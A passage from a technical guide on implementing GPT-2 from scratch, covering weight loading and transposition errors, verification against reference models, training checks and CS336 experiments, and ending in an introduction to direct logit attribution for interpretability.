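A checkpoint is a file of saved weights. Learners often download GPT-2's checkpoint from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Its Transformers library includes a version of GPT-2 that can serve as the reference implementation. The checkpoint for GPT-2 small has 148 arrays of weights: the two embedding tables, 12 arrays for each of the 12 layers, and the γ and β of the final layer norm. Each array has a name, such as `wte.weight` for the token embedding table and `h.0.attn.c_attn.weight` for the matrix that computes the first layer's queries, keys and values.

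The learner's code will use different names for the same weights, so much of the conversion script maps one set of names to the other. Even the official names vary slightly. The file has `h.0.ln_1.weight`, while the library's full language model has `transformer.h.0.ln_1.weight`. *Weight adaptation*, a guide to running GPT-2 on Modular's software, adds the `transformer.` prefix wherever it is missing.

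By default, PyTorch raises an error if the names don't match. With `strict=False`, it instead skips any array it can't place and leaves the model's unmatched parameters at their random initial values. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* loads its weights this way. The loading function still returns a list of missing and unexpected names, but the post's code discards it. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a guide for people who add models to the library, recommends printing every checkpoint weight that the model didn't use.

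#### Splitting the queries, keys and values

The first 768 columns of the fused 768 × 2,304 matrix produce the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values, so the matrix splits into three square ones. The 2,304-element bias splits at the same places. Swapping the query and key weights raises no error, because they have the same shape.

A learner whose code keeps the 12 heads together can stop there. If the code separates the heads, each head gets 64 columns of each of the query, key and value matrices (`d (h k) -> h d k` in einops). Each head also gets 64 rows of the attention output matrix (`(h k) d -> h k d`), because the inputs to that matrix are the heads' outputs.

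In *ChatGPT 2 From Scratch*, the learner divided the model into many small classes, with separate queries, keys and values for each head, to see and control every part. The official checkpoint has no separate arrays for each head, so the weights didn't fit and the learner had to write a custom loader. In 2020, after struggling with the project for more than four weeks, another learner, arora_aman, reported in *Need help with implementing gpt-2 from scratch* that the whole model was written but that loading the pretrained weights was still in progress.

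OpenAI's weights also require biases for the queries, keys and values. In *Alternative Weight Loading from Hugging Face Model Hub using Transformers*, Raschka turns these biases on in the model's settings before loading the weights.

#### The shared embedding and the mask buffers

Because of weight tying, the checkpoint file has no separate output matrix. If the learner's model has a separate output layer, the script must copy `wte.weight` into it. Otherwise the layer keeps its random weights and the model outputs gibberish, even if the rest of the code is correct. Modular and Raschka both make a copy. This is fine for running the model, but if the learner later fine-tunes it, the copy and the original will diverge, which can't happen in GPT-2, where both are the same matrix.

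Some versions of the checkpoint also contain two causal mask arrays per layer, with names ending in `.attn.bias` and `.attn.masked_bias`. Conversion code from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, shows that the first is a triangle of ones marking which positions each token may attend to, and the second is the number −10,000. These arrays aren't weights, and the learner's code builds its own mask, so the script should skip them.

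The full stop at the start of `.attn.bias` matters because a script that skips every name ending in `attn.bias` also skips `h.0.attn.c_attn.bias`, the real bias for the first layer's queries, keys and values.

### The transposition trap

PyTorch's linear layer stores its weights output-first. A layer that turns 768 numbers into 2,304 has a 2,304 × 768 matrix, which PyTorch transposes when it multiplies. GPT-2's checkpoint stores the same matrix input-first, as 768 × 2,304. The library's GPT-2 handles this with a class called Conv1D, a name that has confused many readers because it suggests a convolution. In *Some clarification on Conv1D*, j3m ran it beside PyTorch's linear function and got the same output once the weights were transposed. A convolution that covers one token at a time is equivalent to a linear layer, and the name comes from OpenAI's original code, which did the multiplication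 in a function called conv1d.

Anyone who uses PyTorch's linear layers therefore has to transpose the matrices while loading them. Forgetting usually causes an error, but not always:

| Matrix | Shape in the checkpoint | Shape PyTorch expects | If copied without transposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values, fused | 768 × 2,304 | 2,304 × 768 | Error |
| Queries, keys and values, split in three | 768 × 768 each | 768 × 768 each | Loads, wrong output |
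| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 768 × 768 | Loads, wrong output |
| First MLP matrix | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 × 768 | Error |
| Second MLP matrix | 3,072 × 768 | 768 × 3,072 | Error |
| Token embeddings, as the output matrix | 50,257 × 768 | 50,257 × 768 | Correct |

Suppose the checkpoint has a square matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (1, 1). GPT-2 would compute (4, 6). If the learner copies the matrix into a linear layer as it is, PyTorch transposes it and computes (3, 7). The wrong output has the same shape as the right one, and its values are about the same size, so nothing overflows. In the real model, all 12 layers add a wrong vector like this to the residual stream, and the model generates nonsense.

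*Loading Pretrained Weights & Transfer Learning*, a draft tutorial, has a conversion function that only renames the arrays, so a reader with a fused query-key-value layer gets shape errors for three of the four matrices in each layer. The tutorial's list of common pitfalls advises transposing any matrix whose shape doesn't match. This fixes those three but leaves the attention output matrix the wrong way round, with no error to reveal it. The tutorial also suggests comparing parameter counts, which can't catch the mistake because transposing a matrix doesn't change how many numbers it has. Its loss check is more useful. GPT-2's loss should be about 3 to 4 on an ordinary English sentence, and the tutorial treats anything above 10, which is close to an untrained model's loss, as a sign that something is wrong.

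Raschka's loader raises an error when two shapes differ, but his model has separate query, key and value layers, so four matrices per layer are square and the check can't detect a missing transpose in any of them. His code works because it transposes every attention and MLP matrix by name. Modular also chooses which matrices to transpose by name. It lists only three in its explanation and says the rest are already in the right layout, which is wrong for the second MLP matrix. Its code still transposes that matrix, because it has the same name as the attention output matrix, `c_proj`.

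*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* avoids this work by storing its matrices input-first and taking its weights from Neel Nanda's EasyTransformer library, which has already split them by head. That is a reasonable shortcut for someone who mainly wants to study the model, though they won't have done the conversion themselves.

### Comparing the two models

Both models must get the same token numbers as input. Hugging Face recommends typing in a short list of them by hand instead of using the tokenizer. The learner also has to switch off dropout, which sets some activations to zero at random during training. A new PyTorch model starts in training mode, so if it has dropout layers, it will give different logits each time until the learner calls `eval()`.

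*Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide from the interpretability library TransformerLens, is for people whose version of a model disagrees with Hugging Face's. It suggests testing one token first, then five to ten, then more. With one token, the attention weight is 1 whatever the queries and keys are. If the models agree on one token but disagree on two, the first position's embeddings, the layer norms, the value and output matrices and the MLPs are probably fine, and the error is probably in the queries, keys, scaling, mask or later position embeddings. For example, a one-token test would miss a query matrix that the learner forgot to transpose, though it would reveal the same mistake in the attention output matrix.

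#### Finding the first difference

If the logits disagree, the next step is to compare activations. The reference model in *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* records 208 arrays in one forward pass over nine tokens, including the queries, attention scores and residual stream of every layer. The post tests its layer norm, embeddings and attention separately by giving each one the reference's input and comparing the outputs, so a mistake in one can't affect the test of another. *GPT-2 From Scratch*, by a learner who followed Nanda's tutorial, tests every block against reference activations.

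The learner can still make errors when putting the components together. Hugging Face advises running both complete models and comparing them from the bottom up: the token numbers, the embeddings, the input and output of the first layer, the output of each later layer, and the logits. A mistake affects everything computed after it, so only the first difference matters. For example, if the attention output matrix was left untransposed, the first layer's queries, keys, values, attention weights and weighted averages of the values all match, and the output of the attention step is the first array that differs.

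Modular's *Layer comparison* gives an example from a small model. The embeddings are identical, the first layer differs by at most 0.00000024, and the second differs by up to 0.19 because it has the wrong activation function. The example also includes the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. This is 0.9994 for the faulty layer, so a learner who looked only at that number could easily think the layer is correct.

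The reference model's activations may also differ by design, because EasyTransformer can fold each layer norm's γ and β into the matrix that follows without changing the predictions. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* switches this folding off, along with two similar options, when it loads the reference.

#### How close is close enough

Two correct implementations of the same model rarely produce exactly the same output, because a 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits and the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In *Why Build a Language Model from Scratch?*, galopy (2025) describes checking each layer of the small model SmolLM2 against Hugging Face's version. galopy was surprised that switching from one 16-bit number format to another changed the output. Three ways of computing attention, which should differ only in speed and memory, also gave different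 numbers. galopy had started checking layer by layer after an earlier project failed because of too many untested changes at once.

Sources set different limits. Hugging Face accepts differences of up to 0.001. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* allows 0.0001 plus 0.1% of the reference value. The percentage is sensible because an error of 0.0001 matters little in a logit of −100. The TransformerLens guide is stricter. It reports that 32-bit models usually agree to within 0.00005 and calls differences of 0.0001 or more suspicious, though it allows 0.0005 with PyTorch's faster attention function and 0.01 in the 16-bit format bfloat16.

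Running both models again with 64-bit numbers is a better test than any fixed limit. According to TransformerLens, rounding differences shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a real mistake stays the same size. For example, the small gap between the two versions of GELU looks like rounding and is within Hugging Face's limit at the point where it arises, but it wouldn't shrink in 64-bit.

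The learner can check the match without trained weights. When a model exists only in large sizes, Hugging Face suggests making a small version with random weights and loading those into both programs. But new models usually start with biases of 0 and γ of 1, so the comparison could miss a bias or γ that the learner forgot to apply. OpenAI's trained weights avoid this problem and also let the model produce readable English.

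### What a match proves

If all the logits match, the forward pass is right on the inputs the learner tried. A nine-token prompt gives 452,313 logits to compare. Matching all of them is far better evidence than predicting the same next word, since many slightly wrong models would also continue "I live in France, and I speak" with "French". The match is still weak evidence about other inputs, because a nine-token prompt uses only nine of the 1,024 position embeddings, and a single text doesn't test whether the code keeps several texts in a batch separate. Comparing logits on a batch of different texts, each 1,024 tokens long, would cover most of these gaps.

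Loading weights also overwrites the model's initial weights, so a match doesn't test them. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* runs its code successfully with OpenAI's weights, but the code initializes the attention, MLP and output matrices with random numbers whose standard deviation is 1, where GPT-2's is 0.02. The post ends by promising to train the same code from scratch, and says that any problems will then be about optimization or data, not "mysterious architecture bugs". With that output matrix, though, the first loss would be over 100 instead of about 11.

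Checking the match doesn't test the training code. In *Transformer Lens*, a software engineer who took up the exercise after an AI safety course reports that the tutorial's layer tests caught most of the mistakes in the model. The training loop then needed a couple of rounds of debugging, partly because it didn't reset the gradients between steps. Evaluation code can also be faulty. While fixing his test script, Thomas noticed that his evaluation used only the first five batches, a shortcut he had inherited from code that had to run much more often.

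A match also doesn't show that the learner could explain the model or write it again, because a person can get a match by copying a tutorial closely. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, set himself the separate test of building and training a model from his own notes, without looking at Raschka's book or the code he had written while reading it. He also switched from PyTorch to JAX, another library for building neural networks, so that he couldn't reproduce PyTorch code from memory.

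## Training a small model and learning to run experiments

The learner can check the forward pass against published output, but has no such output for the training code. To check that code, the learner has to predict what the loss should be, run the program, and explain any difference.

### One training step

For n correct tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

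If a model assigned probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to the five correct tokens in a short text, their losses would be 3.00, 2.30, 2.30, 1.20 and 1.61, and the average would be 2.08. Raising e to the average loss gives the perplexity, which is about 8 here. A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity.

Karpathy's *microgpt*, released in February 2026, trains a GPT in 200 lines of Python without any outside libraries. Its training data is a list of 32,033 first names, and its tokens are the 26 letters plus a boundary token that marks where a name starts and ends. The trained model makes up names such as "karai" and "vialan". Like any GPT training program, it repeats a short loop:

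```
take the next batch of text
split it into inputs and targets
logits = model(inputs)
loss = average of -ln softmax(logits)[target]
backpropagate the loss to get a gradient for every weight
let the optimizer update every weight
set the gradients back to zero
```

The targets are the inputs shifted by one token. With a dot for the boundary token, the name "emma" gives five predictions:

```
input:   .  e  m  m  a
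target:  e  m  m  a  .
```

microgpt processes one name per step. Larger programs stack many sequences into a batch, usually by cutting windows of equal length out of one long array of tokens. CS336 gives the example of a window with tokens 2, 3 and 4 as the input and tokens 3, 4 and 5 as the target.

Computing the loss directly from the logits is safer than computing a softmax and then taking its logarithm. If the correct token has logit z and probability p, the loss −ln p equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, minus z. If the correct token's logit is more than about 100 below the largest, its probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the two-step version returns an infinite loss.

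#### Gradients

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases. The gradient of a logit is its token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. An untrained microgpt gives each of its 27 tokens a probability of about 0.037, so the gradient is about −0.963 for the correct token and 0.037 for each of the others (before dividing by the number of predictions). Lowering the loss therefore means raising the correct token's logit a lot and lowering the other 26 a little. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the weights' gradients from these values, multiplying the rates of change along each path through the model and adding the products.

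Karpathy shows how gradients add with L = ab + a, where a = 2 and b = 3. Since a affects L both through the product and directly, its gradient is 3 + 1 = 4. Increasing a by 0.001 raises L from 8 to 8.004, which confirms the result. The same check can test any gradient code. In a comment under Karpathy's *microgpt* code, chanjoongx reports writing all the gradients by hand in NumPy and checking them this way, with a largest error of about one part in a billion. That version also ran about 250 times faster than Karpathy's.

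Because gradients add up, a program has to reset them after each update. If it ran the example twice without a reset, the gradient of a would be 8.

#### The optimizer

The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from each weight. microgpt uses Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

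- m = 0.85m + 0.15g
- v = 0.99v + 0.01g²
- weight = weight − learning rate · m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

Both averages start at zero, so m̂ and v̂ are versions of m and v corrected for that start. On the first step, the corrections make m̂ equal to g and v̂ equal to g². Dividing m̂ by the square root of v̂ leaves only the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a noticeable gradient moves by the full learning rate of 0.01. That is a big move for weights whose initial standard deviation is 0.08, and it's one reason many programs start with a very low learning rate and raise it over the first few hundred steps. microgpt has no such warm-up and lowers the rate linearly to zero.

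Training a model with Adam takes much more memory than running it. For each weight, the computer stores the weight itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages, which together take 16 bytes in 32-bit format. For GPT-2 small, this is about 2 GB before counting activations. Students in CS336 do this calculation for the largest GPT-2 and work out the biggest batch that fits on an 80 GB graphics card.

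#### microgpt's 4,192 parameters

microgpt has one layer, a width of 16, four attention heads and room for 16 tokens. Its parameters are easy to count because it has no biases and no weights in its normalisation:

| Part | Arrays | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention | four of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| MLP | 64 × 16 and 16 × 64 | 2,048 |
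| Output matrix | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| **Total** | | **4,192** |

The output matrix is separate from the token embeddings, unlike in GPT-2. Training for 1,000 steps takes about a minute on Karpathy's MacBook and reduces the loss from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Perplexity falls from about 27, equivalent to an even choice among 27 tokens, to about 11.

### What the first loss should be

An untrained model should spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Each correct token then gets probability 1/V, and the loss is −ln(1/V) = ln V. For microgpt that is ln 27, or 3.30, and the program prints 3.366 for the first name it trains on. *MiniGPT* (Joseph, 2026) reports the same check on a small PyTorch model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time.

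| Model | Vocabulary | ln V | Reported first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 27 | 3.30 | 3.37, on one name |
| MiniGPT | 65 | 4.17 | About 4.20 |
| CS336's TinyStories model | 10,000 | 9.21 | Not given |
| A model with GPT-2's vocabulary | 50,257 | 10.82 | About 11, in Thomas's runs |

The reported losses are slightly above ln V because random weights don't produce perfectly even probabilities. If the logits have a standard deviation of σ, the expected loss is roughly ln V + σ²/2. With GPT-2's width of 768 and initial weights of standard deviation 0.02, σ is about 0.55, so the expected loss is about 0.15 above ln V, or 10.98. A first loss of about 11 is therefore normal for GPT-2's vocabulary.

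A first loss well below ln V is more suspicious than one slightly above it, because an untrained model hasn't learned which tokens are common. The learner may have accidentally loaded trained weights or divided the total loss by the wrong number of predictions. Comparing the first loss with ln V won't reveal a missing causal mask, because random weights can't yet use later tokens.

### Two checks before a long run

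The CS336 staff advise training repeatedly on a single batch until the loss is close to zero. A correct model can memorise one batch quickly. If the loss stops falling before then, the cause may be a part of the model that gradients don't reach, weights that the optimizer never received, or a learning rate that is much too high or too low.

The loss can't always reach zero. If a batch contains "emma" and "olivia", both names start from the same boundary token, so the best the model can do for the first letter is to give "e" and "o" a probability of one half each. That gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the first letter of each name. Averaged over the batch's 12 predictions, the lowest possible loss is about 0.12, so a loss that levels off there isn't a sign of a bug.

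Memorising a batch shows that the model can learn, but not that it is learning the right thing. A model without a causal mask can also memorise the batch, probably faster, and so can one whose targets the learner forgot to shift.

A trivial baseline guards against crediting the transformer with something a much simpler program could do. Karpathy suggests building microgpt in six stages, starting with a table that counts how often each letter follows another, with no neural network or gradients. Part of the fall in loss from 3.3 to 2.37 comes from patterns the table also captures, such as "u" following "q". Only a lower loss than the table's on the same unseen names is evidence that the rest of the model is doing something useful.

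The opposite limit is the lowest possible loss, which was 2.149 for Chang's mirrored sequences. This minimum is rarely known for real text, so learners have to compare their loss with published results for similar models and data.

### How faults look in the loss

| Loss | Generated text | Likely cause | Quick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts far above ln V | Gibberish or one repeated token | Initial weights too large | Print the standard deviation of the logits |
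| Doesn't move | Gibberish | Weights missing from the optimizer, or no gradients | Train on one batch |
| Rises, or becomes "not a number" | Gibberish | Learning rate too high | Divide it by 10 |
| Falls to almost zero, also on unseen text | Incoherent | No causal mask | Change the last input token and see whether earlier logits change |
| Falls to almost zero within a few steps | Repeats the last token | Targets not shifted | Print an input and its target as text |
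| Falls on training text, rises on unseen text | Copies the training text | Too much training on too little text | Stop earlier or use more data |

A missing causal mask is the most deceptive of these faults because the loss looks excellent. In "emma", the target for the first "m" is the second "m", which is also the next input. Without a mask, attention can copy the target from that input. Only the last position has no answer to copy. Joseph's smaller model reads 128 characters at a time, so if it copied 127 targets perfectly and its last prediction had a loss of 1.7, the average loss would be 0.013. When the model generates text, there are no later tokens to copy, and its output is incoherent because it never learned to predict.

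Very low loss can also mean that the model has memorised its training text. Validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, helps distinguish memorisation from a missing mask. It is high if the model has memorised its training text but stays very low if the mask is missing, because the model can then copy the answers in any text. Joseph kept 10% of the text for validation, and the smaller model finished with a training loss of 1.53 and a validation loss of 1.72.

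microgpt can't have the mask fault. It reads one token at a time and keeps a list of the keys and values so far, so later tokens don't exist yet when it makes a prediction, and the code contains no mask at all. Someone who learned only from microgpt would meet the problem for the first time in a PyTorch model that processes all positions together.

microgpt also has no validation set, though it hardly needs one at its default length. The 1,000 steps use 1,000 different entries in the list of names, so the program nearly always computes the loss on a name before training on it. The numbers are very noisy, however. Steps 11 to 13 print losses of 2.80, 2.93 and 3.05, mostly because some names are easier to predict than others. Anyone comparing two versions should average over a few hundred names.

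#### Learning rates that are too high

CS336 introduces learning rates with a toy problem that is simple enough to solve by hand. The loss is the average of the squares of 100 weights, so each weight's gradient is 0.02 times the weight. The weights start with an average square of about 25, and the learning rate shrinks with the square root of the step number. Students try four rates:

- At 1, the first update multiplies every weight by 0.98. After nine updates the loss is still about 21.
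- At 10, the first factor is 0.8, and nine updates bring the loss down to about 3.4.
- At 100, the first factor is −1. The weights change sign and the loss stays at 25. The next two factors are −0.41 and −0.15, and the fourth is 0, so the loss vanishes.
- At 1,000, the first factor is −19, which raises the loss to about 9,000. The second update takes it past a million.

The best of the four rates is the one whose first step is exactly on the boundary between shrinking and growing. CS336 cites similar folk wisdom, that the best learning rate is "at the edge of stability", and requires students to test it on a real model with at least one run that diverges.

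A loss can diverge because of a bug outside the learner's code. In the PyTorch version they tested, the CS336 staff found that a faster arithmetic mode on Apple's graphics processors sometimes used broken code that made training unstable without raising an error.

### The experiments in CS336

Most versions of the exercise stop when a model has trained successfully. CS336 then has students run experiments with the model, using up to 17 hours on an Nvidia B200 data-centre graphics processor. The starting model has 4 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. It trains on about 328 million tokens of TinyStories, which should take 20 to 30 minutes, and its validation loss has to reach 1.45 or lower.

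| Experiment | What students change | B200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Several rates, at least one of which diverges | 2 |
| Batch size | From 1 up to the memory limit | 1 |
| No normalisation | Remove every normalisation step, then try a lower learning rate | 0.5 |
| Post-norm | Normalise after each addition, as in the 2017 transformer | 0.5 |
| No position information | Remove the position encoding | 0.5 |
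| MLP without a gate | Use a two-matrix MLP instead of the default three-matrix one | 0.5 |
| OpenWebText | Train the same model for as many steps on web pages | 2 |
| Leaderboard | Anything, within 45 minutes per run | 10 |

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a model to see what that part contributes. The table lists four ablations. Students submit learning curves for each experiment and keep a log of everything they tried. A leaderboard entry should at least beat a loss of 5.0, which the staff call a naive baseline.

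People without a B200 can train on an eighth as much text. On an Apple M4 Max laptop with 36 GB of memory, the staff's code processed 41 million tokens in 36 minutes on the graphics processor and 1 hour 22 minutes on the CPU, and reached a validation loss of 1.80. The handout's opening claim of fluent text in under five minutes presumably refers to a shorter run. The staff relax the validation loss target to 2.00 for laptop users and suggest that they test modifications only on TinyStories.

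The OpenWebText experiment shows students that a higher loss does not always mean a worse model. Web pages are harder to predict than children's stories, so the same model gets a higher loss on them. Losses per token are also not comparable between models that use different tokens, because a long token is harder to predict than a single letter. nanochat, Karpathy's current program for training small chat models, avoids this problem by reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes in the text. Joseph's larger model has a loss of 1.478 per character, or 2.13 bits per byte. A model whose tokens average four bytes could have a higher loss of 3.28 per token but only 1.18 bits per byte.

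### Changing one thing, and repeating the run

Changing only one thing in an experiment can take careful planning, as CS336's MLP ablation shows. The course's default MLP has three matrices and the simpler one has two, so swapping them at the same width would also remove a third of the MLP's parameters. Students therefore widen the simpler MLP from 1,344 to 2,048, which gives it 2,097,152 parameters per layer against the default's 2,064,384, a difference of under 2%.

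Holding everything else fixed can also make a comparison unfair. A model without normalisation may diverge at the learning rate that suited the original but train well at a lower one. CS336 has students plot a curve for each rate. The general rule is to change one part and give each version comparable tuning, which requires more runs.

Joseph's two models are less informative in this respect. The larger one has a validation loss of 1.478, against 1.724 for the smaller one, but it also has a longer context, a different learning-rate schedule, more dropout settings and more training steps, so it's impossible to tell which change lowered the loss. nanochat's records have the same limitation. The second record introduced faster 8-bit arithmetic, but it also used 26 layers instead of 24 and less text per parameter, so the 4% saving in time can't be attributed to the arithmetic alone.

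To tell whether a difference is real, you also need to know how much results vary when nothing changes. The aim of nanochat's *Leaderboard* is to beat the largest GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. In March 2026 Karpathy ran one training command seven times and got scores of 0.2512, 0.2537, 0.2549, 0.2568, 0.2573, 0.2584 and 0.2677. Three of the seven are below GPT-2's score.

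The mean is 0.2571, and Karpathy accepted the record on that basis. But the standard deviation is about 0.005, so the mean is uncertain by about 0.002, three times its margin over GPT-2. Without the best run, the average would have been 0.2554 and the recipe would have missed the target. The next record is much safer, with an average of 0.2690 over five runs. Karpathy's first two records each rested on a single run that beat GPT-2 by 0.002 or less, well within the variation between runs.

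A student who ran the command once could have concluded either that the recipe beats GPT-2 or that it doesn't. But CS336's budgets leave little time for repeats, since each ablation gets half an hour and a single run takes 20 to 30 minutes. One run can show a large effect, such as divergence, but a small gap between two curves is weak evidence. Repeating a run takes little compute with microgpt, but the code sets the random seed to 42, so a second run prints exactly the same losses unless the learner changes the seed.

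Small models can guide work on larger ones, but their results don't always transfer. Karpathy likes to test ideas on a 12-layer nanochat model that trains in about five minutes. A batch of half a million tokens suited that model, but the 26-layer model did better with a million. The changes behind the fifth record, however, came from experiments on the 12-layer model and worked at 24 layers. CS336 warns that some leaderboard winners may not work as well at larger scales.

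### What a GPT-2-grade model costs

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* puts the cost at $43,000, based on $8 per chip-hour. nanochat's record-setting runs use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which rents for about $24 an hour.

| Date | Training time | Cost | CORE score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
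| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | $43,000 | 0.2565 | |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | 0.2585 | First nanochat record |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | $70 | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | $66 | 0.2602 | Larger batches |
| 4 March | 2.02 hours | $48 | 0.2571 | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | $43 | 0.2690 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 hours | $40 | 0.2626 | More changes found by an AI agent |

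The last record comes from *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy calculates that the cost fell 600-fold in the seven years to January, or about 2.5-fold a year. These models match GPT-2's test score but differ from it in architecture and training data. The costs cover only the training steps of the final run, and leave out evaluation and all the runs that didn't set a record. For example, Karpathy tried three other datasets and found each one worse before the March dataset change worked.

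GPT-2 small costs even less to train. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a model of its size took 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach a loss of 3.28 in early 2024. By autumn 2025, competitors in a public speedrun had cut that to 2 minutes 20 seconds, which would cost about a dollar at nanochat's price. Vergnes (2026) spent more and trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters in 43 hours, working in the evenings (*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*). Vergnes described every run completely in a settings file and found that this helped when the first training problem appeared.

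Cost is therefore a weaker reason to stay with tiny models than it was when the exercise became popular. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) already uses nanochat as its first case study. But a learner can discover a mistake in microgpt within a minute, and five-minute runs still allow far more attempts in a day than two-hour runs.

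### What the training step leaves out

Training exercises come with a question and a way to score the answer. CS336 tells students which parts to remove, supplies the data and the budget, and measures success by validation loss. AI systems can now do much of this work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous attempts by 18 AI models to improve the speedrun's optimizer. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in under nine days. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, regards the speedrun as useful evidence of how far agents can accelerate AI research, partly because people's earlier progress on it is public.

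Much safety research starts without a numerical score for the behavior being studied. Two samples in the CS336 handout differ in how consistently they refer to their characters. The model trained on 328 million tokens writes about a girl called Lily, whose name and pronouns stay the same throughout. The model trained on 41 million tokens writes about Sue, then mentions "his best head", and soon has Tim talking to someone called Polly. A reader might naturally conclude that longer training taught the model to keep track of characters.

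The samples can't support that claim, because there is only one from each model and the staff presumably picked them. "Lily" may also be so common in TinyStories that the model would write it anyway. A proper test would need many prompts with rare names and two characters each, the same generation settings for both models, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as losing track. It would also need stories in which the correct character is mentioned first, to distinguish keeping track of characters from the simplest alternative, repeating whichever name came last.

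The test does not require a larger model, and a learner could run it on a laptop after finishing the assignment. But the learner would have to think of the control without any hint from the loss curves, and decide whether character tracking in a children's-story model is worth a week of work. Nanda, Hobbhahn and others who recommend the exercise treat these skills as something to learn afterwards, from research projects.

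## What it teaches for interpretability

Someone who has written GPT-2 can print or change any number the model computes between its tokens and its logits. Mechanistic interpretability depends on that access, but there are too many numbers to inspect one by one. The structure of the code provides a way to sort them, starting with the two lines in each layer that begin `x = x +`.

### The final vector is a sum

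Because layers only add to the residual stream, the vector at any position just before the final layer norm is

x = token embedding + position embedding + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs + 12 attention biases

That is 170 vectors of 768 numbers each, and the equation is exact. (The MLP outputs include their own biases.)

The 144 heads are hard to see in efficient code, because it joins the results of a layer's 12 heads and multiplies them by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that multiplying each head's result by its own rows of that matrix and adding the 12 products gives the same vector. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares this to the dot product of (2, 3) and (3, 4), which is 2 × 3 + 3 × 4. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently, and only later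 layers can use what they add.

An MLP's output can be split further into contributions from its 3,072 inner numbers, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies one fixed row of W_out, and the result is added to the output. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 MLPs.

Elhage and colleagues think of the residual stream as a communication channel. A head in layer 2 can add a vector that an MLP in layer 9 reads, even if no layer in between uses it. But the channel has only 768 dimensions, which all the model's neurons share. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up room by subtracting what an earlier layer wrote.

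### Direct logit attribution

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's row of W_E. The dot product distributes over addition, so the logit is a sum of contributions, one from each of the 170 terms. Computing these contributions is called direct logit attribution.

Researchers often apply direct logit attribution to the difference between two logits, such as " Paris" minus " Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so a head that raised them all by 5 would look important without changing the model's predictions. Taking the difference cancels such shifts. It also cancels contributions that raise both answers equally, such as those that only indicate that the next word is a city.

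Suppose a toy model has vectors of four numbers, and the row for " Paris" minus the row for " Rome" is d = (1, 0, −1, 0). The final vector is the sum of three terms:

| Term | Vector | Dot product with d | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| One head | (3, 0, −3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| One MLP | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum** | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

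The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so layer norm halves it (with γ at 1 and β at 0). The head raises the logit for " Paris" by 3 relative to " Rome", and the MLP lowers it by 1. The logit for " Paris" ends up 2 higher, which makes " Paris" e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as " Rome".

#### Why layer norm gets in the way

Most of layer norm fits this scheme. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be done to each term separately. γ can be folded into a copy of the output matrix, and β adds a constant to each logit. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fit, because the standard deviation depends on all the terms together.

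The shares in the table correctly divide up the result of this one run, but they don't predict the effect of removing a term. If you remove the MLP's vector, the sum becomes (3, 2, −3, −2), with a standard deviation of 2.55. The logit difference rises from 2 to 2.35, whereas subtracting the MLP's share of −1 would give 3. Removing the embeddings raises it to 2.83, although their share is zero.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared its share of the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector. Over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They then replaced the standard deviations with constants, one layer norm at a time, while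 fine-tuning the model for 300 steps, which reduced the error to zero. The new model's loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a model that was fine-tuned equally but kept its layer norms.

The 49% figure may overstate the problem for people who use logit differences. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, so a 1% change in the standard deviation can move a logit by up to about 1, but it would move a logit difference of 3 by only 0.03.

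#### What the shares can show

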